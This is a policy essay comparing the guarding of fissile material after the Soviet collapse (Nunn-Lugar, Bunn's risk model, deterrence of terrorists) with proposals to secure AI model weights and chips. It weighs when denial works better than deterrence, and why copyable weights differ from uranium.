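# Guarding fissile material rather than deterring terrorists as a model for AI weight security

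## Nuclear material, model weights and the policy that would be copied

Nuclear material security means guarding and counting the uranium and plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb so that nobody can steal them. From the early 1990s, the United States paid for a great deal of this work in Russia and the other former Soviet states. Officials and analysts came to argue that terrorists are hard to deter but cannot make the material themselves, so guarding it would stop them from building a bomb. Some writers on AI strategy now want to handle advanced AI the same way, by guarding a model's weights, which are the files that hold its abilities, and the specialised chips that run it. The obvious doubt is that weights, unlike uranium, can be copied by anyone who holds them.

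### What a bomb needs

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear explosion. In practice, it is highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, and producing either starts with natural uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. According to Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, most power reactors run on uranium with no more than 5% uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium usually has over 90%. Regulators call uranium "highly enriched" at 20% or more, but this threshold is partly a convention, since in theory a practical weapon could use uranium enriched to somewhat above 10%.

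Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A separate plant must extract it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90% plutonium-239. The plutonium in ordinary power-station fuel is only 50 to 60% plutonium-239, but Friess and colleagues count it as usable in weapons too.

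Producing highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium requires mines, conversion works, and either an enrichment plant or a reactor with reprocessing. Iran already had working centrifuge plants when it began enriching to 60% in April 2021, and nearly three years later it held about 124 kg of HEU. No terrorist group has anything comparable. *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology from the start of George W. Bush's second term, bases its whole policy on this limit. It argues that because terrorists cannot produce HEU or plutonium, governments could reliably prevent nuclear terrorism by securing every existing stock. It adds, citing a study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, that a sophisticated group might well be able to build a bomb if it had the material. The policy depends on both claims, because unsecured material would be much less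 frightening if such a group couldn't turn it into a bomb.

The usual figures for how much material a bomb takes come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets a "significant quantity" at 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. This is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is not the minimum for a bomb, though people often read it that way. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The official figures are therefore partly a budget decision, and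 7 kg of missing plutonium could still be enough for a bomb.

The material needed for a weapon can fit in a briefcase, but world stocks are large. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts them at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025, or more than 100,000 significant quantities. Russia and the United States hold well over 90% of the HEU, and states without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 tonnes, so securing the world's HEU mainly requires dealing with two governments.

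### Cooperative Threat Reduction, 1991 to 2014

In August 1991 hard-liners in Moscow failed to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its nuclear weapons were left in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher who had worked on the problem in the Clinton White House, writes in *Cooperation to Secure Nuclear Stockpiles* (2006) that Washington's first worry was who would control them. Ukraine had the world's third-largest arsenal on its soil, though it never had full control of it. The military brought every short-range weapon back to Russia by May 1992. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan later agreed to give up the long-range ones, persuaded in part by promises of American aid.

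Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had pushed the law authorizing this aid, the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, through Congress that autumn. They attached it to a bill on conventional forces in Europe, the U.S. Congress's *CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), and it became law on 12 December. It let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its existing budget on helping the Soviet Union transport, store, safeguard and destroy weapons. The program became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, though many people still call it Nunn-Lugar.

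Later accounts often describe the Cooperative Threat Reduction program as an effort to keep bombs away from terrorists, a purpose it acquired only after several years. Congress listed three dangers in the 1991 law: that the weapons would be divided among successor states in an unsafe or unstable way; that someone would seize, steal, sell or use them; and that weapons, parts or know-how would leave Soviet territory and add to proliferation worldwide. The list does not mention terrorists. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) traces how the purpose changed. At first, many in Congress saw the money as an emergency response to chaos in a collapsing state. In 1992 and 1993, once that crisis had eased, supporters recast the program as a long-term effort to stop other countries from acquiring Soviet weapons and materials. Terrorism became a prominent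 concern only in the middle of the decade, after a Japanese sect attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve agent in March 1995 and experts warned Congress in 1996 that poorly secured Russian sites could supply terrorists.

Bunn (2012), in *Beyond Crises*, traces what he believes is the first warning of a terrorist bomb in a US government report to 1967. The law's backers could therefore have argued from terrorism in 1991, and the words "theft" and "sale" could cover it, but they made their case on other grounds. Getting the warheads out of Ukraine was a success in bargaining with a state, so it is weak evidence that guarding material keeps it from terrorists.

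Work on the material itself started late. In July 1992 Congress's auditors reported in *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (GAO, 1992) that most of the $400 million had yet to go to any specific project. American negotiators did propose help that year with material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A), meaning the guards, barriers, access rules and measurements that keep nuclear material from being stolen. Bunn recalls that they felt no great urgency because they assumed Soviet sites were in good order. The Soviet system had been sensible enough for a closed country, where the borders were shut, nuclear workers lived well and the KGB watched everyone. Those conditions ended when the Soviet state collapsed. In 1992 a worker at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. By late 1994 a US intelligence committee had concluded that no nuclear facility in the former Soviet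 Union had adequate safeguards.

Russian officials at first refused to let Americans into any site that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1993 they agreed to joint work on a single production line, which posed little danger because it handled only low-enriched uranium. This changed in 1994, when the Department of Energy allowed the American weapons laboratories to deal directly with the Russian ones, whose scientists they already knew from joint research. Within months the laboratories had signed contracts and started work, and by 1995 the number of sites was growing fast.

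The attacks of 11 September 2001 widened the program and made counterterrorism its settled public justification. In 2002 the Group of Eight industrial democracies set up a partnership in which the United States pledged $10 billion over ten years and the other members promised to match it. In early 2003 the Bush administration announced that it had expanded the program's focus to support the war on terrorism. Congress soon allowed some of the money to go outside the former Soviet Union, and the administration first did so in 2004, to help Albania get rid of chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service put annual spending on these programs at about $1.65 billion across several departments by fiscal year 2013.

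Barack Obama then took the subject to heads of government. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* lists four summits on nuclear terrorism: Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. They covered only civilian material, which was a large omission because, on current estimates, about 1,100 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of HEU are in weapons or available for them.

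By the time of the Seoul summit, the United States had finished most of its planned upgrades at Russian warhead sites. The agreement that gave the Defense Department legal cover there lapsed in June 2013. By then Russia was richer and less willing to let foreign contractors into military sites. Some work on nuclear material continued under a narrower arrangement. In late 2014 Russia told the United States it would accept no more help securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and little cooperation has resumed since. In October 2025 Russia formally left the agreement under which it had pledged to keep 25 tonnes of plutonium from old weapons out of military use.

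### Weights, training and compute

The AI systems that strategists worry about are very large files of numbers. To train a model, a developer starts with numbers that do nothing useful and has computers work through an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers a little at a time to improve the model's output. The final numbers are the model weights, and they hold whatever the model has learned to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that training a leading model takes months and tens of thousands of AI chips. Developers do not fully know what a new model can do until they test it.

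Training and running a model both need compute, the processing power that chips supply, but running one copy takes only a small fraction of the chips used in training. Those chips load the finished weights, take in a question or task and calculate a response. Someone who steals the weights has therefore skipped the expensive part, much as someone who steals highly enriched uranium (HEU) has skipped the centrifuges. A thief who has the weights still needs some chips to run the model, which is one reason proposals to guard weights tend to come with proposals to track hardware.

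Most of what a developer can do about misuse depends on where the weights are. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells access through a website or programming interface, so it can see what customers ask for, refuse some requests and cut off accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model privately and retrain it, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that hostile users could strip out its safeguards and strengthen it in dangerous subjects. Publication is irreversible because nobody can recall every copy. A theft has the same result if the stolen weights end up on the public internet.

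Unlike uranium, model weights can be copied. Stealing 25 kg of highly enriched uranium gives the thief 25 kg and leaves the owner with 25 kg less, whereas someone who steals weights can make as many copies as they can store, and the original stays where it was.

### The proposal

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the training-data company Scale AI. Most of the attention went to their idea for deterrence between great powers, in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. They do not trust deterrence to work on "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Deterrence works by influencing intent, they argue, and these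 actors are less predictable, so the aim has to be to limit what they are able to do.

"Superintelligence Strategy" divides nonproliferation into three parts. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Information security means protecting model weights and the research behind them. AI security means putting safeguards on models the public can use, such as filters on dangerous requests and checks on customers' identities.

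"Superintelligence Strategy" makes the nuclear comparison most explicitly for chips. It proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", with licences for sales, a record of every transfer and inspectors who check that the chips are where the owner declared them to be. The paper gives several reasons for the parallel. Chips, like enriched uranium, come out of a difficult industrial process that few can master. The amount of compute largely determines how capable a model is, and the paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects, which an inspector can count. The paper compares weights to secret weapon designs and recipes for pathogens, although other writers would compare them to uranium.

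Hendrycks and colleagues bring up Nunn-Lugar at the end of their discussion of chips, only to show that bitter rivals can cooperate on custody out of self-interest. The United States wanted Russia to keep track of its fissile material, they reason, because neither country would gain if it went astray, and Washington could urge China to safeguard its AI chips on the same grounds. They write that unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia threatened the world until the United States started the program, which "helped contain them". This account leaves out how long the work took. The law dates from 1991, serious work on Russian nuclear material began in 1994, and upgrades at warhead sites were still going on in 2008. They also credit the Nonproliferation Treaty with uniting the powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands, but that treaty, which opened for signature in 1968,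 is mainly about which states may have the bomb. In both cases, they attribute a later worry about terrorists to an arrangement that governments first made with other states in mind.

They want model weights secured well enough to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and employees who might leak a model on principle, but they consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Trying to do so, they argue, could take years of extreme effort and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also worry less about a rival superpower stealing a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction than about the same model being on the open internet, where terrorists could download it too. They therefore want governments to agree never to allow the release of the weights of any model with, for instance, the skill of an expert virologist. They expect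 all these measures to hold only temporarily, giving governments time to stockpile protective equipment and make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

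## Deciding whether to guard the means or deter the group

Much of the case for guarding fissile material or AI models rests on the belief that terrorists do not respond to threats. Hendrycks and colleagues adopt this belief in a sentence or two, much as American officials did after 2001. It deserves a closer look because guarding is expensive, and a government that could deter everyone would need less of it.

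### What a threat needs in order to work

Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening to make the actor suffer for it. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, list what this takes. The threatening state must be able to hurt something the other side values, which usually means finding out who the other side is. The other side must value that thing more than what it expects to gain by attacking. It must also believe that the state will strike back if attacked and will leave it alone if not. Their test for whether someone goes ahead compares two products. In symbols, an attacker holds back when

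p × L > s × V

Here p is the chance that the attacker is caught and punished, L is what the attacker would then lose, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, and V is what success is worth to the attacker. The units don't matter as long as L and V share them.

A government considering giving a nuclear bomb to a terrorist group might value the target's destruction at 100 and everything it would lose to retaliation at 1,000. If the group has an even chance of destroying the target, the government's expected gain is 50. If the government thinks the chance of discovery is 90%, its expected loss is 900. Even at 10%, the expected loss is 100, so it should still hold back. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 5%.

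In another example, the group's members are ready to die, so they count prison or death as a loss of only 10. Success is again worth 100 to them and they have an even chance of it, which gives them an expected gain of 50. That outweighs the loss even if punishment is certain, so better detective work cannot deter them.

Guarding the material lowers s, the group's chance of success. If s falls to one in a hundred, the expected gain falls to 1, which is less than the small loss that the group's members do care about. A calculating group would then use its people and money for something else. A group that ignores the odds would try anyway, and would fail 99 times in 100. Trager and Zagorcheva use the term "deterrence by denial" only for discouraging the attempt, and treat making it fail as defence. Locking up uranium does both, so unlike a threat, it can protect a city from a group that doesn't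 weigh its expected gains and losses.

The loss in the inequality must also be one that the attacker would avoid by not attacking. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) reports that, before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies judged Iraq unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States, except in revenge or if a war was about to bring the regime down. A ruler who expects to lose everything anyway is in much the same position as the group that is ready to die.

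### Whether terrorists are out of reach

The Bush administration took the pessimistic view in its 2002 National Security Strategy. In the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, it wrote that traditional deterrence would not work on an enemy who seeks martyrdom and whose best protection is having no state. It was a little more hopeful about the leaders of rogue states, though it thought threats of retaliation were "less likely to work" on them.

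The chapter supported threat reduction aid, but it argued at greater length that the United States must be ready to strike first. Bunn considers the fear that hostile states would arm terrorists fundamental to the case for invading Iraq. So the belief that terrorists cannot be deterred leads to guarding fissile material only when combined with the claim that terrorists cannot make it themselves. If they cannot, whoever holds the existing stocks can keep it from terrorists without a war.

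That same year, Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, reported on a study by RAND, a policy research institute, for the Pentagon's research agency, which wanted a theory of deterring terrorists to match the Cold War one. Davis and Jenkins found the Cold War theory a poor fit, partly because deterrence involves offering the adversary a trade. The United States had nothing to offer al-Qaeda because it meant to eradicate the group, and al-Qaeda knew this. But they also thought it a mistake to treat al-Qaeda as a single actor. An attack needs leaders, lieutenants, recruiters, suppliers, foot soldiers and funders, and a wealthy funder living in comfort has a lot to lose. Even the leaders, who would readily sacrifice a recruit's life, disliked operational risk, because a failed mission wastes a martyr and makes the organisation look weak.

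They concluded that deterrence is "both too limiting and too naive" a concept for the war on terrorism, and proposed a wider mix of force, threats, persuasion and inducements. People who say that terrorists cannot be deterred like to quote that line, but the rest of the study gives their view less support.

Trager and Zagorcheva go further and argue that threats can influence most groups. A major attack takes years of preparation, and at the start nobody knows whether it will succeed. That uncertainty lowers the expected gain in the inequality. Suppose a financier thinks a plan has a 2% chance of success and values success at 100. His expected gain is 2. A one-in-ten chance of a punishment he rates at 30 gives an expected loss of 3, so he should not fund the plan. The same threat would not deter a bomber who has reached the target and has an even chance of success. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore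 advise states to threaten punishment for involvement early in a plot and to aim the threat at the less committed members.

For people who don't care about prison or death, Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening their cause. Most groups on the US terrorist list care mainly about a local conflict, whose outcome Washington can change. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its aims and made clear that they would stop if it helped al-Qaeda. Later events undercut another of their examples. In 1996 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed to spare Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the bargain had generally held. Their article came out in early 2006, and by that July Israel and Hezbollah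 were at war.

Trager and Zagorcheva concede that nobody can deter a highly motivated group whose aims are the exact opposite of the threatening state's, and they put only parts of the al-Qaeda network in that category. Bunn, writing the same year, thought that only one or two groups in the world were both interested in a bomb and capable enough to have some chance of getting one, and al-Qaeda headed his list. So threats may well work on most terrorists and still fail on the ones who want a nuclear weapon. Trager and Zagorcheva find that denial can work on every type of group, although a group may respond to a well-defended target by looking for an easier one. Al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were easier to reach than American sites elsewhere.

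### What guarding buys, in Bunn's model

Bunn's 2006 model tries to quantify the chain of events that ends in a terrorist nuclear explosion. It starts with the number of capable groups and the chance that each makes a serious attempt to get a nuclear weapon or material in a given year. Each attempt follows one of four routes, each with its own chance of success. A group that gets material must then turn it into a working bomb, deliver the bomb and detonate it.

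For illustration, Bunn assumes two groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in any year, or 0.6 attempts a year between them. His figures for the routes are these:

| Route to the material | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
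| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 20%, the chance that an attempt yields material. Bunn puts the chance of building a bomb from it at 40% and the chance of delivering the bomb at 70%. Multiplying the three gives a 5.6% chance that an attempt leads to an attack. At 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly chance of an attack is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or 29%. He estimates that an attack would cost $4 trillion, so the expected loss is about $1.17 trillion per decade.

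The formula also shows what each policy would contribute. Bunn works through one package of security upgrades. It halves the success rate of both kinds of theft. It makes black-market purchases 40% less likely to work, because fewer thieves have anything to sell, and it discourages a fifth of the attempts. The ten-year risk drops from 29% to 14%. Taking that package apart, and changing some other inputs, gives the following:

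| Change to Bunn's inputs | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Theft half as likely to work | 21% |
| Also, black-market purchases 40% less likely to work | 17% |
| Also, groups make 20% fewer attempts | 14% |
| Counterterrorism instead: 20% fewer groups, and the rest 40% less likely to succeed | 15% |
| The full security package and counterterrorism together | 7% |
| No new policy, but states hand over material half the times a group asks | 40% |

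Halving the chance of theft cuts the total risk by less than half, because a group can still buy material or ask a state for it. The reduction could be even smaller because groups choose the route they expect to work. If every would-be thief turned to the black market, and the market was as well supplied as before, the total risk would fall only to about 25%. However, most of what reaches the market has to come from theft, so better security should reduce that supply too.

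The counterterrorism row differs from the 9.4% in Bunn's paper because his calculation starts from 3.4%, the yearly chance of an attack, when it should start from 5.6%, the chance per attempt. With that corrected, the two approaches reduce the risk by almost the same amount. This is relevant to the criticism that the American programs in Russia worked only on supply and ignored the people who wanted a bomb. Davis and Jenkins give the criticism some support, since they read the history of terrorism as showing that governments succeed by crushing the immediate threat and then dealing with its causes. On Bunn's numbers, a government that only guards material misses about a third of the available reduction. Bunn recommends both approaches, but he sees a practical reason to put effort into custody, because governments know where their uranium is until somebody steals it, after which it could be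 anywhere.

All of this depends on inputs that Bunn calls plausible but does not claim to have measured. He counts three to six known attempts to acquire a weapon or material in the fifteen years before he wrote, which for two groups is an attempt rate of 10 to 20% per group per year. He uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. The known rate alone would put the ten-year risk between 11% and 21%.

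A specialist writing on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called the calculation detailed and plausible but thought such an attack unlikely because the material is so hard to get. The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that the whole danger was exaggerated. A Cato Institute essay on nuclear alarmism takes the same view, arguing that when the Cold War ended, people who had feared the great arsenals began to fear small states, and then tiny groups of terrorists.

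Much of the disagreement is about how many hurdles there are in one of Bunn's steps. He gives a group a 40% chance of turning material into a bomb. If that required ten separate successes, each with an 80% chance, the group would manage it 11% of the time, and the ten-year risk would fall to 9%. But adding hurdles can make almost any outcome look impossible. A group with one good engineer is more likely to clear several of them, and it can try again after a setback, so multiplying the chances as if they were independent overstates the difficulty.

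No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn published. His inputs put the chance of twenty years without an attack at about 50%, while a risk ten times lower puts it at about 94%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by roughly two to one, but that doesn't settle the question, especially as security at many sites improved in the meantime. Bunn also argues that the stakes justify action even if his estimate is far too high. A 1% risk per decade would still mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year. The United States was spending about $1.65 billion a year on threat reduction by 2013, so at that level of risk the programs would have had to remove about two-fifths of the risk to pay for themselves. At Bunn's own estimate, removing a fiftieth would have been more than enough.

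### States that might supply a bomb

A policy of guarding material assumes that its owners want to keep it. In Bunn's table, a terrorist group's request to a state for material succeeds only one time in twenty, because he expects fear of retaliation to hold governments back. The last row of the second table shows how much depends on that fear.

Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that a leader who did not mind retaliation would use the bomb himself, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only if he expects to stay anonymous. No nuclear cases exist, so they tested that expectation against a decade of ordinary terrorism. Investigators had identified the group behind 73% of high-casualty attacks, and behind 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more people on the soil of the United States or a major ally.

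Lieber and Press argue that once a group is identified, its sponsor should be fairly easy to identify too. A government would trust only a group it had worked with for years, and those relationships are well known. Few states sponsor terrorists, and when Lieber and Press wrote, Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

The 97% figure measures how often investigators find the group. The argument that they would also find the sponsor relies on the short list of suspects. But the inequality doesn't require a chance of discovery anywhere near 97%. The imaginary government above had reason to hold back if that chance was over 5%, and a real government seems unlikely to risk its existence on a 95% chance of staying hidden.

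A reader of *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), Lieber and Press's own summary of the article, raised a sharper objection, that a government might admit the bomb was its own but blame a rogue faction in its security services. The reader noted that the United States had done little to Pakistan after finding Osama bin Laden there. Press answered with a mock briefing in which an adviser proposes this plan to Iran's supreme leader, and predicted that such an adviser would be hanged. He thought no ruler would stake his country on the mercy of enemies who had just lost a city. He allowed that if a regime collapsed, a rogue commander might really get hold of a bomb. Washington feared something close to this in 1991, and deterrence would not help in that case because there would be no government left to threaten.

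The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), objected in its headline that the danger had not gone away. By Bunn's numbers, this is right, because a gift or sale by a state accounts for only a twentieth of the chance that an attempt succeeds. Theft and the black market account for the rest, and the owner's fear of retaliation does not deter a thief.

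American policy still tried to extend the threat. It relies partly on nuclear forensics, which means tracing material to its source by its physical make-up. The mix of isotopes, or forms of an element with different atomic weights, depends on the mine, enrichment plant or reactor that the material passed through. Investigators can in principle match seized material, or the debris from an explosion, to its source, but they need samples for comparison, and Press notes that the collection has gaps. Lieber and Press play down the laboratory work in their policy brief for the Belfer Center, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. Intercepted calls, informants, allied tips and routine police work produced the high identification rates for ordinary attacks. They also think that officials who complain in public about weak forensics do harm, because a hostile government might believe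 them.

In May 2008 Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser, told representatives of some 80 governments that the United States would hold any state, group or individual "fully accountable" for supporting or enabling terrorists' efforts to get weapons of mass destruction. That included providing money, expertise or shelter, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Broad Threat to WMD Accomplices*. In a nuclear policy paper quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Policy Paper Embraces Clinton Era “Lead and Hedge” Strategy*, the United States also promises to hold state sponsors accountable for their proxies.

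The Washington Examiner's *The New Deterrence* welcomed the breadth of the word "enabling", arguing that it would worry passport forgers, couriers and corrupt border guards, and might even cover negligence. Punishing negligence would give careless governments a reason to guard their stocks. Some would need that reason, since Bunn observes that countries that don't feel threatened by nuclear terrorism tend to spend too little on security. But it would also give a government that had lost material a reason to keep quiet when others most needed to know. And it would have fit poorly with the work in Russia, where American engineers gained access only because Russian institutes were willing to show them what was wrong.

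### Intent and capability in the AI version

Hendrycks and colleagues would restrain rival states by influencing their intent, and terrorists and pariah states by limiting their capabilities. The conditions for deterrence look achievable for the great powers. Spies can find out who is running a large project, and the data centres it needs are expensive, hard to hide and almost impossible to defend against missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, so that a country that stays within the limits can expect its rivals to leave it alone.

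Most of the strategy's threats are of sabotage, though, which is closer to denial than to punishment. A cyberattack that ruins a training run makes the project less likely to succeed, but the government behind it loses little else. The rival faces punishment in the usual sense only at the top of the escalation ladder, where the threats are against things unrelated to AI. Both halves of the strategy therefore limit capability. For a great power, the limit is a threat that discourages the attempt, whereas for a terrorist group it has to be in place beforehand. According to the strategy, the first half also depends on the second, because sabotage deters only rational actors and smugglers must therefore not supply extremists with large stocks of chips.

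Pariah states are hard to place in this scheme. A government such as North Korea's has a capital, an army and a ruling family that it values and an enemy can find. By the logic of Lieber and Press, it should be fairly easy to deter from anything on the scale of a nuclear attack. But Hendrycks and colleagues mention that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and fear of punishment has evidently not stopped it. Trager and Zagorcheva expect this pattern, because a powerful state's response grows with the size of the attack. A pariah state might therefore be willing to steal a model but afraid to use it to start an epidemic. Guarding the weights would address the theft, and the threat of retaliation might prevent the epidemic.

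### Who has something to lose

To use a stolen model, a group would need help from several kinds of people and organisations, many of them easier to threaten than the group itself. Suppose a company that resells AI chips could make $10 million by diverting a shipment, but would lose $200 million of future business if inspectors found out. It would have good reason to stay honest if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in twenty. Hendrycks and colleagues propose penalties of this sort, including fines, criminal charges and a ban on further shipments. These work best on established firms, because a shell company set up for one deal has no future business to lose.

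Employees of AI developers can also be identified and punished, since they have careers to lose and usually live in a country whose courts can try them. This may matter a good deal, because theft with inside help is the largest entry in Bunn's table, at 45% of the chance that an attempt yields material. The threat of prison is most likely to deter someone tempted by money. Someone who leaks a model on principle has already decided that the cause is worth a sacrifice, and is more like the group that is ready to die. To stop that person, a developer has to rely on limiting who can access the weights.

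Davis and Jenkins wanted Washington to announce that any state which even tolerated terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction on its soil would face "the full wrath of the United States", and that Washington would accept weaker evidence of guilt than usual. A similar warning about stolen models would have some effect where a group needed a large data centre, because the host government would almost certainly notice one. It would have much less effect if the group could run its copy on a few chips in a rented building, because the government might not know about the operation and so could not stop it.

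### Tracing a copied model

Punishment also requires identifying the culprit, which is difficult when models can be copied. If investigators obtain the file, they can compare it with the developer's original. An unmodified copy will match exactly, and a lightly retrained one will usually still be close. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, is harder to prove because the two models need not share any weights. Investigators would have to rely on similarities in how the models behave. If the thief runs the model in private, investigators may have neither the file nor its outputs to study. They may have only malicious software or a disease outbreak, and a virus may contain no evidence of which model helped design it.

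Uranium from one plant can differ measurably from uranium from another, so a forensic match points to the place that made it, and perhaps to the government that let it go. Exact copies of a model are identical, so even a perfect match identifies only the developer, who is the victim of the theft. It doesn't show who took the file or how many people have had it since. A developer could give each site or partner a slightly different version, which would let investigators trace a leaked copy to a building or a company. Further training might blur these differences, however, and a thief who had two versions could compare them to find the marks.

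Holding the source responsible would be odd for AI, because if terrorists used a model stolen from an American company, the source would be American. The sensible version would penalize the developer for negligence, which might improve its security but would not deter the thief.

Ordinary intelligence work could still find the thief, as it found the perpetrators in the cases Lieber and Press studied. Lieber and Press attribute that success to the enormous effort governments make after many people have died. Copying a file causes no immediate deaths, so the search may start late and involve few people. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI-assisted attacks may themselves be harder to trace, which could tempt even a state that retaliation would otherwise deter. A government that had no hope of hiding its part in a nuclear attack might believe it could hide its part in a cyberattack.

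Because weights can be copied, one theft can also help other groups. Bunn's model treats each attempt as independent, since a group that steals uranium does not share it with rivals. Suppose instead that the first successful thief publishes what it stole, as could happen with weights, so that every later group starts with it. With Bunn's other inputs unchanged and six attempts in a decade, the chance of at least one attack rises from 29% to 52%. Halving the chance of theft lowers that to 39%, a bigger drop than the same improvement gave for uranium. The inputs are guesses about nuclear groups, so only the comparison carries over to AI, and even that probably understates the added risk. Bunn could assume only two capable groups because so few people could hope to build a bomb, but a published model might help many people he would not have counted.

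## Choosing what to guard: weights, chips or both

A terrorist group that wants a nuclear bomb needs fissile material, a design, explosives, electronics and people who can put them together. Governments could try to deny it any of these, but they have put most of their effort into guarding the material. Their reasons suggest a way to decide what to guard in AI.

### Six questions to ask of an item

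Each "yes" to the questions below is a reason to guard the item.

1. Does the attack require it? If the group can use something else, guarding the item only changes the plan.
2. Is it too hard for the group to make? Locks are useless around something the group can produce at home.
3. Do only a few places hold it? Every extra site costs money to protect and is another chance for something to go wrong.
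4. Can its owner measure it? An owner who doesn't know how much there should be will not notice that some has gone.
5. Does taking it leave a gap? A gap can alert the owner. It also means that the thief has only what the owner lost, and cannot give the same item to ten other groups.
6. Will it stay scarce? Guards cost money every year, and the money is wasted once the group can get the item elsewhere.

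| | Required? | Too hard to make? | Few places? | Measurable? | Leaves a gap? | Stays scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes | Few owners, many sites | Yes, with some error | Yes | Yes |
| Bomb designs | Yes | Not for skilled physicists | No | No | No | No |
| Weights of a closed frontier model | For some attacks | Yes, at first | Yes, until a leak | The file, but not the copies | No | No |
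| AI chips | Yes, but only a few to run a model | Yes | Few makers, many owners | Yes | Yes | For some years |
| Algorithmic knowledge | To train a model, but not to run a stolen one | Partly | No | No | No | No |

These entries are judgements. Fissile material does well on every question, though not perfectly. Two governments own nearly all the highly enriched uranium (HEU), but they keep it at many sites, and no plant can measure its stock exactly. The amount needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, so it doesn't shrink from year to year the way the computing needed for a given AI skill does.

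### Why material mattered more than designs

Every bomb needs a design, but a design does badly on the other five questions. The best evidence comes from the Nth Country Experiment, a secret project of the 1960s. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory now known as Lawrence Livermore, which designs American nuclear weapons, wanted to know what a few capable physicists with no knowledge of such weapons could do using only unclassified sources.

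According to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtained and published the surviving reports, the laboratory gave the job in spring 1964 to two physicists with new doctorates, and a third joined the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that the members' expressions wouldn't give anything away. They chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem, but still had a final design after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, eventually told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

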